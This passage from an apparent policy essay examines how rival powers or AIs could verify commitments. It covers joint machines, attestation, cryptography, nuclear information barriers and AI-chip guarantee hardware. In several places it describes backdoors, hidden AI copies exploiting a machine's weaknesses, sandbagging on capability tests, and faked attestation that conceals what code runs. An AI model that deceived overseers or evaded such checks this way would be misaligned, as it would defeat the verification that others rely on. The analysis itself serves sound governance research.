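Deals between great powers might combine several of these methods. In one scenario in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows which might dominate. Enforcement relies on "iterated growth", AI-assisted commitments, and third parties.

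### Hidden resources

Wei Dai's fallback protects A if M detects that B hasn't transferred everything. If M fails to detect this, it carries out the agreement even though B has kept something back.

Suppose A and B each have 100 units of resources, and M can turn each unit it receives into 1.3. If both contribute everything and M divides the result equally, each gets 130. If A hides 20, M turns the remaining 180 into 234 and gives each party 117. A also has its hidden 20, so it ends up with 137 to B's 117.

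For each unit A hides, it keeps that unit but loses 0.65, its half of the 1.3 that M would have made from it. A therefore gains by hiding units unless M can at least double what it receives. B has the same incentive, and if both hide everything, each is left with its original 100.

M can remove this incentive, without having to find any hidden units, by giving each party units in proportion to its observed contribution. If A hides 20, it gets 80 × 1.3 = 104 from M, for a total of 124 including the 20 it hid. That is less than the 130 it would have received by contributing everything, and B still gets its full 130.

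M has to determine what each contribution is worth. This is easy for gold, which M can weigh, but harder for the factories, patents and trained engineers that A and B may also contribute. Economists have proved that in markets for different kinds of indivisible goods, no rule can capture all the gains from trade and also ensure that nobody profits by hiding something.

Proportional payment also fails if A can use what it hid against M. Suppose A uses its 20 hidden units to attack M after M has produced the 234. If the attack succeeds, A gets all 254, including its own 20. If it fails, A loses the 20 and M confiscates A's share. A does better by hiding and attacking than by being honest if its chance of success is above 130/254, or about 51%. If M can't tell who attacked it and gives A its 104 anyway, a chance of about 17% is enough.

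The incentive to hide weapons grows as the agreement succeeds. One hidden weapon adds little to A's power while B has ten. Once M has scrapped all the others, it may be the only weapon left, and A could use it to demand everything M owns. M can't realistically offer enough for each weapon to outweigh that. M would do better to keep some weapons until inspectors have searched both parties' territory, and perhaps permanently. But a backdoor is more dangerous in an armed machine, so the earlier checks on M become even more important.

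### Copies and allies

An AI can hide a copy of itself more easily than it can hide a weapon. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Pagnia and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with digital services, where the seller can't stop a customer who returns something from keeping a private copy.

B can verify that a particular computer no longer contains A. The simplest method is to melt the computer. If the parties want to reuse it, B can fill its entire memory with random data and then ask for the data back. If the computer returns every bit, it had no room left for A. B must know how much memory the computer has and make sure the computer isn't getting the data from another machine. Neither method would reveal a copy of A stored elsewhere.

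A stored copy can't do anything until it runs on a computer. Inspectors could therefore look for computers large enough to run A, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. They would have to keep looking, because such computers may become smaller and cheaper.

A surviving copy of A would also have a motive to interfere, because M has to serve B as well as A, and the copy would prefer a machine that served only A. It would know M's program in detail, including any weakness that A noticed during construction and didn't mention. Even without weapons, it might exploit that weakness or persuade someone else to.

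The commenter who raised the order-of-transfer problem was more broadly concerned that each party would need a way to trust the promises of everyone who owes allegiance to the other. If A is a state, its government could shut down and transfer its submarines to M, but one captain could still refuse to surrender a submarine. A may be honest and still unable to prevent this. M therefore needs a rule for partial failures that doesn't treat every captain's disobedience as a betrayal by A, but also doesn't let A blame every betrayal on a captain.

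### Repairing M after the hand-over

M's parts will eventually wear out, and a replacement chip needs the same checks as the original. If A and B have shut down, they can't watch the replacement being built. They could make spares at the start, but keeping spares intact weakens the method of building 20 devices and taking 19 apart.

Suppose the parties keep ten of the 20 devices, one for immediate use and nine as spares, and inspect the other ten perfectly. If A altered one device, there is a 50% chance that it is among those they keep, and it will eventually end up in M if M needs all the spares. When they kept only one device, that chance was 5%. To keep ten devices and hold the chance at 5%, they would have to build 200 and take 190 apart.

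M could also make its own replacement parts, using a factory that A and B approved before they shut down. Only outsiders and surviving copies of A or B would then have a motive to tamper. But nobody would be there to notice an honest mistake, and a faulty M that inspects its own parts may approve more faulty ones.

Correcting the program is harder, because anyone who can correct it can also change the agreement. B could describe any rule that works against it as a bug. The parties could require each change to come with a proof that the new program still meets the original specification. This would allow fixes to slow or badly written code, but not to a mistake in the specification itself, such as the rule that let B take back its gold bar and still collect A's coins.

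If A and B survive in some form, they could correct such a mistake by mutual consent. But the party that benefits from the mistake would have little reason to agree, unless the two had settled in advance how to share the losses from mistakes, when neither knew which of them a mistake would favour.

A and B can deal with some of these problems before the hand-over is complete. If M first runs for a year with a tenth of each party's resources, A and B can both still look for faults, and each has enough left to refuse to continue until they agree on a repair. This trial would probably expose many honest mistakes, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until M controls everything.

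## Ways to prove or share a program without building a new machine

In 2009, Wei Dai asked for a less costly way to prove source code. Several methods might work, and most of them run on ordinary computers. We can compare them with joint construction by asking whom each party must trust, what stays secret, what the method can enforce, and how a cheater could defeat it.

### A chip that reports what it is running

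The cheapest substitute is remote attestation, in which a chip sends B a signed report of which program it is running. The chip has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It signs the report with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one.

The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the computer that even its operating system is not supposed to be able to read. If A owns the chip, attestation works like this:

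1. The chip's manufacturer gives it a secret from which it derives a private key, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The chip loads the program into the TEE and computes the program's fingerprint, called the measurement.
3. B sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and B's number.
5. B checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the agreed executable.

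The random number prevents A from replaying an old report (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). For the last step, B needs the executable, or source code with a reproducible build. If A supplies only the fingerprint, B learns that a program with that fingerprint is running but not what it does (Imamura, *Attestable Audit*, 2026).

Attestation costs almost nothing compared with building a machine. But a report about one chip doesn't rule out that A is running something else on a second computer. B also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the manufacturer knows the chip's signing key or the secret it is derived from, and so could sign a false report.

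### Why it matters who holds the chip

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on TEEs, all of which require physical access to the computer. The first, Battering RAM, uses a module that costs less than €50 to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. WireTap costs under $1,000 and takes less than 45 minutes, and TEE.fail costs about the same and takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Both give the attacker an Intel signing key, which the attacker can use to sign false reports.

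In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel machine. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's AI chips while running programs without any protection. A could use the same trick to convince B that an AI was running the agreed code inside a TEE when it was running different code outside one.

Intel responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with this kind of access, and it advised those who rely on its chips to check how well the machines are physically protected. It kept that position in its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also treats these attacks as out of scope and plans no firmware updates. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix its current chips with an update, and Sakurai considered waiting for better hardware unrealistic as of 2026.

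The manufacturers' position is reasonable for most of their customers. A hospital that rents a server from a cloud company worries about hackers and curious employees, and the cloud company has little reason to attack its own server. But if A holds the chip that is supposed to constrain it, A has both the best opportunity and the strongest motive to cheat. A can take as long as it likes, and $1,000 is a small expense compared with the stakes.

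Engineers have therefore turned to proving who holds a chip. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel chip belongs to a named owner. Intel's tool makes these statements valid for five years by default. B would want a much shorter period, because A could acquire the chip before the statement expires. Sakurai's system does something similar for chips from several manufacturers and adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. Imamura recommends that a third party with no reason to attack either side host the machine, and suggests cloud companies.

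This brings back the trusted third party. Two firms may accept relying on a chip manufacturer and a cloud company, but two rival states probably won't. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* mentions that the United States government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and require the recipient to keep the demand secret, so a foreign government whose program ran in an American data centre would not hear about it.

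A and B could instead keep the chip in a room they both guard. Attestation would then be a useful extra check on what the chip had loaded, but they would already have done much of the work of joint construction.

### Proving something about secret code

A might be willing to prove that its program never attacks first but unwilling to show B the program. Proof-carrying code doesn't help, because B can't check the proof without seeing the program.

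In 2007, Sagar Chaki, Christian Schallhart and Helmut Veith proposed a way for companies to check software they buy from suppliers who won't reveal the source code. The two sides share control of a server. The customer decides which checks it runs, and the supplier controls its communications. The supplier gives the source code to the server, which runs the checks and certifies the results. The supplier can examine each message before it reaches the customer, to make sure it contains only what the two sides agreed to disclose.

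The server is itself a small joint machine. It doesn't own anything, so a fault can leak a secret or approve bad code but can't take over the parties' resources. Both sides still have to trust its hardware and watch for hidden messages in its signatures. Many signature schemes use random numbers, and a compromised server could choose those numbers to encode parts of the source code.

Imamura's design replaces the shared server with two attested programs that anyone can inspect. One compiles A's secret source code and signs a report linking the source's fingerprint to the executable's. The other runs checks on the source and produces a report linking the source's fingerprint to the results. B then confirms that both reports concern the same source and that A's machine is running the executable from the first report. The prototype implements only the second program, which ran a security scanner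 on a Python script.

A could run many checks and report only the ones its program passed, so B should choose the checks beforehand. A also mustn't have access to the chips that sign the reports.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require a special chip. Suppose A wants to prove, without revealing how, that it can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. A shuffles the three colours at random, paints the map, and covers every country. B picks a border, and A uncovers the two countries on either side. If their colours differ, A reshuffles the colours and the two parties repeat the process.

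B learns nothing about the colouring, because each round it sees only two different colours in a random order. But if A has no valid colouring, at least one border must separate two countries of the same colour. On a map with 10 borders, B has at least a 1/10 chance of picking such a border each round. A's chance of cheating for 200 rounds without being caught is at most 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. Over a network, A covers the countries by sending a cryptographic commitment to each colour, which it can reveal later but not change.

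In principle, this works for code too. We can translate "I have a program with this fingerprint, and it passes this check" into an enormous map that A can colour only if the statement is true. Practical systems use equations instead of maps, but Imamura notes that the amount of computation still grows with the complexity of the check, and judges these proofs impractical for compiling software or running long tests on it.

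A might be able to prove a narrower statement to B. A could write an ordinary proof that its program meets the specification, and then prove in zero knowledge that a small proof checker accepts it. B would still have to read the specification, and wouldn't know whether A was running that program. A could also attach a zero-knowledge proof to every output, showing that the agreed program produced it. B could then reject any output without a valid proof, but couldn't stop A from acting in other ways.

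### A joint machine made only of messages

Secure multiparty computation lets A and B run a program together without showing each other their inputs. Each party's computer holds random-looking pieces of the program's data, and the two computers run the program by exchanging messages, so A and B don't need to build a shared machine.

Suppose A and B would each disarm if the other did, but neither wants to look weak by being the only one to offer. Let x be 1 if A is willing and 0 if it isn't, and define y the same way for B. They want to compute x × y, which is 1 only if both are willing. If A is unwilling, the answer is 0 whether or not B is willing, so A learns nothing about B.

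To keep the numbers small, we use only the last digit of every result, so 7 + 4 = 1. A splits x into two shares that add up to x, keeps one and sends the other to B. A chooses its own share at random, so the share it sends is equally likely to be any digit. B does the same with y.

Addition is easy, because each party can add up the shares it holds. To multiply, the parties first need shares of two random digits, a and b, and of their product, c. Neither party may know a, b or c. Suppose both parties are willing to disarm, and the shares are as follows.

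| | A's share | B's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| **y** | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| **a** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **b** | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| **c** = a × b | 5 | 3 | 8 |

They then do three things:

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and announces the result. A announces 5 and B announces 0, so d = x − a = 5. They do the same with y and b, announcing 9 and 9, so e = y − b = 8. The random digits a and b hide x and y.
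2. A computes c + d × b + e × a + d × e using its own shares of a, b and c, and gets 5 + 45 + 16 + 40 = 106, which becomes 6. B computes the same thing without the last term, and gets 3 + 20 + 32 = 55, which becomes 5.
3. They announce these results and add them. 6 + 5 = 11, which becomes 1, so both are willing.

This works because x = a + d and y = b + e, so x × y = c + d × b + e × a + d × e. Additions and multiplications are enough to carry out any calculation of a fixed length, so in principle A and B could run M's whole program this way. This would be far slower than running the program on one computer, especially if it contained a large neural network.

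Neither party has to trust the other's computer, and they don't need an outsider if they use a cryptographic protocol to create the shares of a, b and c. More elaborate versions detect a party that changes its shares. But no version can detect a party that lies about its input, so B could say it is willing to disarm when it isn't. And since fair exchange is impossible without a third party, whoever gets the answer first can quit before the other gets it.

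### Controlling things with a shared key

The bigger limitation is that a calculation produces only numbers. If the answer is "scrap the weapons", A and B still have to scrap them. The protocol can control something in the outside world only if a cryptographic key controls it.

In some signature schemes, A and B can each hold a share of a signing key and use it to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into a valid signature, so A and B never have to put their shares together. If they also create the key in shares, no complete copy ever exists for either to keep. A satellite that accepts only signed commands could then obey only the commands that A and B sign together.

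In a threshold scheme, any large enough group of people who hold shares can use the key. Suppose the key is 5. We draw the line 5 + 3x and give A, B and an arbitrator its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two points determine the line, and so the key, but one point alone leaves every key possible. Real schemes use remainders, as the last-digit arithmetic did. A and B can carry on if the arbitrator's share is lost, and the arbitrator can help if A or B loses a share. However, the arbitrator could also join with either of them to cheat the other.

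Keys control digital money well because the money is just a record that changes when somebody presents the right signature. They control weapons less well because A's engineers can try to replace the lock on a missile that stays in A's bunker. The same problem arises if M controls the missile remotely.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital assets and transfer them by fixed rules. A and B could use one as an escrow program to swap digital coins. They don't have to trust each other or any single computer, but they must trust most of the network. Ordinary smart contracts are public, so they keep nothing secret.

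A mistake in a contract can be as damaging as one in M's program. In 2016 somebody exploited an error in The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, to take about 3.6 million of its coins. Most of the network then agreed to change the record and return the money, which showed that a large enough majority can overrule a contract. A contract also can't detect whether B has scrapped a missile, so the parties must trust somebody's report.

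### When one honest participant is enough

Some cryptographic systems need public numbers computed from a secret that nobody should know, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Their designers create these numbers in a setup ceremony. The first participant picks a secret number, uses it to compute a public value, and destroys the secret. Each later participant mixes in another secret number, publishes the new value, and destroys that secret. The final secret combines all of these secret numbers, so if the cryptography is sound, nobody can work it out unless every participant kept or leaked theirs.

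Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 received 141,416 contributions. The result is safe if even one contributor destroyed their number. A party that takes part doesn't have to trust anybody else, because it can destroy its own number.

One good random number is enough to make A and B's shared coin random. In joint construction, however, a single dishonest builder may be enough to ruin the machine, because good code doesn't repair bad code elsewhere in the program.

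### A language model as the go-between

Cryptography can evaluate any rule that the parties can write as a list of additions and multiplications. Suppose A and B want to know whether some division of a disputed valley would suit both of them better than war. Each could write a frank account of its plans and fears, but nobody knows how to express "read these and suggest a fair border" as such a list.

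In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a capable machine-learning model as a trusted third party. The parties agree on a model and restrict what it may receive, what it may reveal and to whom. The model keeps no memory of the conversation afterwards. If it may only answer yes or no, each answer reveals at most one bit of information, so the parties can limit leaks by limiting the number of questions.

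If A and B rely on a model, they lose the mathematical guarantee that a cryptographic protocol would give them. The model might misinterpret the documents, and B might write its account to skew the model's answer in B's favour. Whoever trained the model might have given it a backdoor or a bias toward one side. The parties also have to run it somewhere, which means trusting a TEE and its keeper or building a machine together. Still, a model used only for advice is much less dangerous than one that controls both sides' weapons, because either party can ignore a suspicious answer.

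OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, demonstrated part of such a system with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. An evaluator may want to test a company's model without revealing the test questions, while the company wants to keep the model private. In the demonstration, both sides could inspect and approve the test code before it ran in a TEE. The model and the questions stayed private, and only the agreed results left the TEE.

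The partners used a small public model and harmless questions in place of real secrets. They showed that two organisations can run a test they have both approved without handing over their materials. They did not show that the system would withstand a determined cheater who held the hardware. The demonstration also involved a test rather than a binding agreement, so neither side had to give up control of anything.

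### How the methods compare

| Method | Whom each party must trust | What stays secret | What it can enforce | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure joint construction | Nobody else, if it can follow every step | Little, since both read M's program | Whatever M physically controls | A hidden flaw in M, or resources held back |
| Remote attestation | The chip's manufacturer and keeper | Data inside the TEE | Nothing by itself | Physical access to the chip |
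| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody else | The code | Nothing by itself | A badly chosen statement |
| Secure multiparty computation | Nobody else | Inputs, except what the answer reveals | Whatever a shared key controls | False inputs, or a party that quits early |
| Smart contract | Most of the network | Usually nothing | Transfers of digital assets | A programming error, or a hostile majority |
| Language model as intermediary | The model, its trainer and the machine's keeper | Everything but the permitted answer | Nothing by itself | Manipulation or a backdoor |

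Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* groups the ways AIs could make credible commitments. One group relies on AIs' ability to read each other. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs try to provide some of the same assurance without full transparency. Another group relies on an arbitrator, which several AIs might build and monitor together. A third relies on chains of trust, where A and C can deal with each other through B if both trust B. The neutral host of an attested chip has the same role as B.

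Leskelä's arbitrator resembles M, but its main job is to judge whether an AI's promises are sincere. That would probably take vastly more computing power than the AI has, and might still fail. Leskelä notes that researchers can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons. M has an easier job because it doesn't have to judge whether A is sincere, which matters much less once M holds A's weapons.

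Leskelä also discusses delegation, in which a party appoints an agent with different incentives to act for it. Others must be able to verify the agent's incentives, and supervised replacement is one way to allow this.

Smart contracts and locks with shared keys are examples of what Leskelä calls automatic devices. They are credible because they are simple enough for outsiders to understand, but they handle unexpected events badly. They also lend themselves to threats. Leskelä expects most ways of proving a commitment to favour cooperation, because the victim of a threat can usually refuse to help verify it, as with supervised replacement. But B could make a threat credible without A's help by putting a large deposit in a public smart contract that destroys the money unless B carries out the threat. The contract would need a reliable report of what B had done.

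### What the December 2026 announcement means for these methods

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithms. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics.

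Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing on the discovery. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common families of public-key methods.

If he is right and the weaknesses lead to practical attacks, attestation would be affected most. Intel and AMD chips sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, so an attacker might be able to work out a private key from the public one without physical access to the chip. Switching to a different signature method may require a new chip. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the US National Security Agency warned that the built-in components that a device's security depends on may be difficult or impossible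 to update after purchase.

Ethereum's ceremony also depends on elliptic curves. If someone could compute its secret directly from the public result, it wouldn't matter how many participants had been honest. Many shared keys and smart-contract accounts have the same weakness. Some zero-knowledge proofs do too, but others rely only on hash functions, and the announcement gives no reason to doubt those.

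The secrecy of the shares in the disarmament example doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. If A's share of x is truly random, B can't work out x from its own share even with unlimited computing power. But the parties still need cryptography to create the shares of a, b and c without a trusted dealer, and to stop outsiders from reading their messages. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, so secrets that must last for decades are more exposed than a payment that settles tomorrow.

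A and B can therefore still make cryptographic agreements after the announcement by switching to post-quantum methods, although confidence in those can change too. MeriTalk reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, which experts said falls far short of breaking either. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses described in their joint statement are unrelated to that work.

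Two advanced AIs would worry more specifically that one of them had found such a weakness and told nobody. The weaknesses had always been there, and the companies that found them restricted access to the details. With a secret discovery of this kind, A could propose a protocol that every published expert considered secure, and then break it. B would be in the same position as if it had agreed to use a chip with a flaw only A knew about.

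Joint construction can rely much less on cryptography. When both parties are in the same room as M, they can compare whole files instead of fingerprints and toss a real coin instead of exchanging commitments.

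## Machines that rival states have built, or propose to build, together

The closest real examples of secure joint construction are instruments for checking nuclear warheads. Suppose party A has promised to dismantle a warhead, and party B wants to know that a sealed container holds a real one. B could open the container to check, but would then learn how A designs its weapons. If B has no nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids A from helping B get them. A and B therefore need a machine that measures the radiation from the container and shows B only whether the contents pass an agreed test. Arms-control engineers use the term "information barrier" for the hardware, software and procedures that hide everything else.

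### What the inspector and the host each have to check

B, the inspector, has to establish that the machine's reports are accurate, which engineers call authentication. A, the host, has to establish that the machine leaks no secrets, which is called certification. Each task makes the other harder, because the easiest way for B to authenticate the machine is to watch the raw measurements, which A has to hide.

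Even correct yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if B gets enough of them. Suppose the machine reports whether a container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium, the mass is between 0 and 4 kg, and B can choose a new limit for each measurement. B starts at 2 kg and then always picks the midpoint of the remaining range, so each answer halves it. After ten answers, B knows the mass to within 4 grams. A must therefore ensure that nobody can change the limit after the parties have agreed on it.

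They also have to decide who supplies the machine. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumes that the host will, even if both sides design it, because equipment at A's nuclear site has to meet A's safety and security rules. This gives A the better opportunity to cheat. If B supplied the machine, A couldn't safely let B take it home after it had measured a warhead. Countries faced a similar choice under the Open Skies Treaty, which provided for unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the visitors' aircraft before the flight or supply its own, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

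### The British and Norwegian detector

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to develop an information barrier together. Their instrument checks whether plutonium is weapons-grade, meaning mostly plutonium-239 with little plutonium-240. Each isotope gives off gamma rays with characteristic energies, which the instrument uses to work out the ratio between the two. It shows only whether the ratio is above an agreed limit.

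*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a light, battery-powered device that uses ordinary commercial electronics. Britain couldn't share weapons information with Norway, so the engineers used none. This made joint design easier because neither side had to hide part of the design from the other.

They wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a high-level language that needs a compiler. The other is in assembly language, where each line corresponds closely to one processor instruction. The Ada version is easier to read, but a corrupt compiler could alter the program, as Ken Thompson showed. An inspector can compare the assembly version with the finished executable almost line by line.

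Early prototypes measured radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In autumn 2012 the team took the instrument to a nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland and measured plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams each, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The team then improved the calculation and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards. By 2015 the instrument could confirm in a laboratory that a sample was weapons-grade.

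The two governments still called it a research tool. The team could count the wrong answers in the laboratory because it knew what each sample contained. In a real inspection only the host would know, and the team was still working out how to interpret a pass or a fail. A pass would show only that a container held the right kind of plutonium, not that the plutonium came from a warhead.

In a December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegian experts played inspectors from an invented country, Luvania, who wanted to use a detector in a storage building in another invented country, Torland. Their British hosts, citing security, wouldn't show them plans of the building or discuss how the warhead containers were constructed. The inspectors therefore couldn't tell whether the host could fool the detector, for instance by hiding weapons-grade plutonium behind the wall next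 to an empty container. They never worked out a suitable way to use the detector. Even a perfectly built M would have the same weakness, because it could act only on what reaches its sensors.

### The Russian detector

The AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) came out of the Trilateral Initiative, a programme that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran from 1996 to 2002. Smith and MacArthur (2019) report in *AVNG* that all three worked on the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov, built it. Its red and green lights show whether a container holds plutonium, whether it holds more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.

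The designers gave the machine two modes. In the secure mode, it shows only the lights. In the open mode, which is for samples that aren't secret, it also shows its full detector readings, so that an inspector can confirm that the lights match them. This check is useful only if the machine works the same way in both modes, because a cheater would want it to show correct results in the open mode and false ones in the secure mode.

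*AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the design guards against this. One computer takes the measurements and does the calculations. A second controls the system and receives signals from sensors that detect whether the container has the grooves that mark its contents as not secret. Data can pass only from the first computer to the second, so the second can't signal to the first which mode the machine is in.

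A dishonest programmer could get round this by making the measurement computer recognise the test samples. Russia had produced all the plutonium samples for the tests, and their certificates stated their masses and compositions. The program could give correct results for anything that resembled one of them and show three green lights for everything else. Nothing suggests that VNIIEF did this, but testing alone might not have exposed it. Luke concedes that relying on measurements of plutonium standards was "not the ideal solution" for authentication. The American team's knowledge of the design was better evidence, because the two sides had written the specifications together and reviewed the parts and test results over several years.

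The demonstration took place in Sarov over three days in June 2009. The American observers stayed in a conference room elsewhere and never entered the room with the machine. They followed the work by telephone and watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, which then appeared in that day's video. They also telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera" and chose which sample the operators would measure next.

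Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every measurement produced the correct lights. A 3.5 kg sample with a ratio of 0.07 passed all three tests. The operators also measured two 1 kg samples, one of which had too much plutonium-240, and an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. They then filled in the groove on one container so that the machine would treat it as secret, and measured it in the secure mode. When they opened a door during a secure measurement or cut the power, the system shut down as intended.

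These are good results from a small test. Kondratov and colleagues list only one sample measured in the secure mode. They list no measurement of the fourth plutonium sample, which weighed 2 kg and had a ratio of 0.1, so it lay at both limits and would have been the hardest to classify. The baggage tags were good evidence of when the Russians had made the video, but the camera couldn't show what the computers were doing. Thron and colleagues acknowledge that authentication generally can't produce absolute confidence, and that inspectors have to build up confidence from many partial checks.

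### The detector with a 1970s processor

The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to make authentication easier by choosing a processor that nobody could have sabotaged with warhead inspections in mind. The prototype they described in 2019 uses an Apple IIe home computer with extra circuit boards, whose designs they created and made public. Its processor is the 6502, the 3,500-transistor chip from 1975 mentioned earlier. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip's circuits and reproduced them in a simulation, so each side can compare its own chips with a public reference.

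The computer is slow, but fast enough for a gamma-ray detector. Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype with laboratory radiation sources rather than warheads. They showed that such an old computer can handle the measurements, but they did not test the whole arrangement against a hostile host.

Using old chips protects the parties only if the chips really are old. Party A could manufacture a new chip with a Trojan and print a 1970s date on it. The parties also need to check the rest of the instrument, because a sabotaged radiation sensor could feed false data to an uncompromised processor.

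### Why a joint machine would be harder

None of these instruments holds any power. The British–Norwegian detector gives one yes-or-no result, and the AVNG gives three. If either instrument gives a wrong result, A may get credit for dismantling a fake warhead, but B still has its own weapons and can demand another inspection. By contrast, if M makes a serious mistake after the hand-over, A and B may no longer be there to object.

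The instruments are also much easier to test. Engineers can put a known sample in front of a plutonium detector and see whether the right lights come on. They can't test M's response to an unforeseen crisis this way, because there is no agreed right answer to compare it with.

Luke's first condition for designing a machine with an adversary is a narrow, well-defined problem. The AVNG met this condition, since it had to report on only three properties of plutonium, but it still took a long time. The design requirements date from 2001, before work on the machine began, and the demonstration came eight years later. At first the two teams met twice a year, and they also held monthly calls. Luke thought they should have communicated more, and complained that the long schedule caused high staff turnover. Part of the delay came from budgets and policy rather than engineering. Luke concluded that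 adversaries can design a machine together, but that doing so takes a great deal of work.

Years of joint work also carry a risk. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side from confidence that one would notice if it cheated. Inspectors who get to know their hosts well may mistake trust for that confidence, and engineers who had spent a decade building M together would be at least as likely to do so.

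### A guarantee processor for every AI chip

The proposals for AI come closer to a joint machine, because some of them would control something valuable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British government research funding agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record, encrypt or block them. The study calls the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

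Suppose A and B agree that neither will use more than a certain number of calculations to train a model, and A trains one on 10,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts the calculations on its own chip and sends a signed, encrypted total to the others. The processors add up the totals and sign a statement that A stayed within the limit. B doesn't learn the exact total or anything about the model.

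The guarantee processors could also enforce the limit by blocking their chips. The owner of the chips could set the rules, or a group of states could set them by vote. To keep every chip up to date, each guarantee processor might block its chip whenever its own software was more than three months old. Whoever approves the updates would then have a great deal of power. If A and B both had to approve each update, either could shut down all the chips on both sides within three months by refusing.

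If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the chip's secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign statements that others will believe. The mechanism could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks by states, the design to be public, and the parties to monitor the supply chain.

They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. They also point to problems the hardware wouldn't solve. A developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and a state at war could replace the chips in its weapons with ordinary ones.

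Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. Ansari also describes an alternative that spreads 10,000 locks across the AI chip. Each would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat many locks instead of one, but the locks would have no protective enclosure.

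Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. Most of the difference comes from waiting for new chips to replace old ones, which is a strong argument for first trying equipment that fits existing chips.

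Ansari also thinks the parties should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA does when it inspects nuclear sites, rather than to make hardware fully tamper-proof. That standard is sensible for a treaty that B can leave when it catches A cheating. It wouldn't be enough for M, because evidence of tampering does B little good once A controls everything B handed over.

### Data centres that both sides trust

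The flexHEG design encloses an AI chip that nobody can fully check without destroying it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider having rival states manufacture the chips together instead. They expect Nvidia, which designs such chips, and TSMC, which makes them, to object to revealing their trade secrets to a rival state.

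Harack and colleagues therefore rely on simpler equipment placed around the chips. The parties could build this equipment together in an older factory or check it afterwards, and might need only several months of focused work to develop and deploy it. Their scheme for checking A's use of AI has four stages:

1. A and B inspect A's data centre and a second one in a neutral country, and keep both under continuous monitoring.
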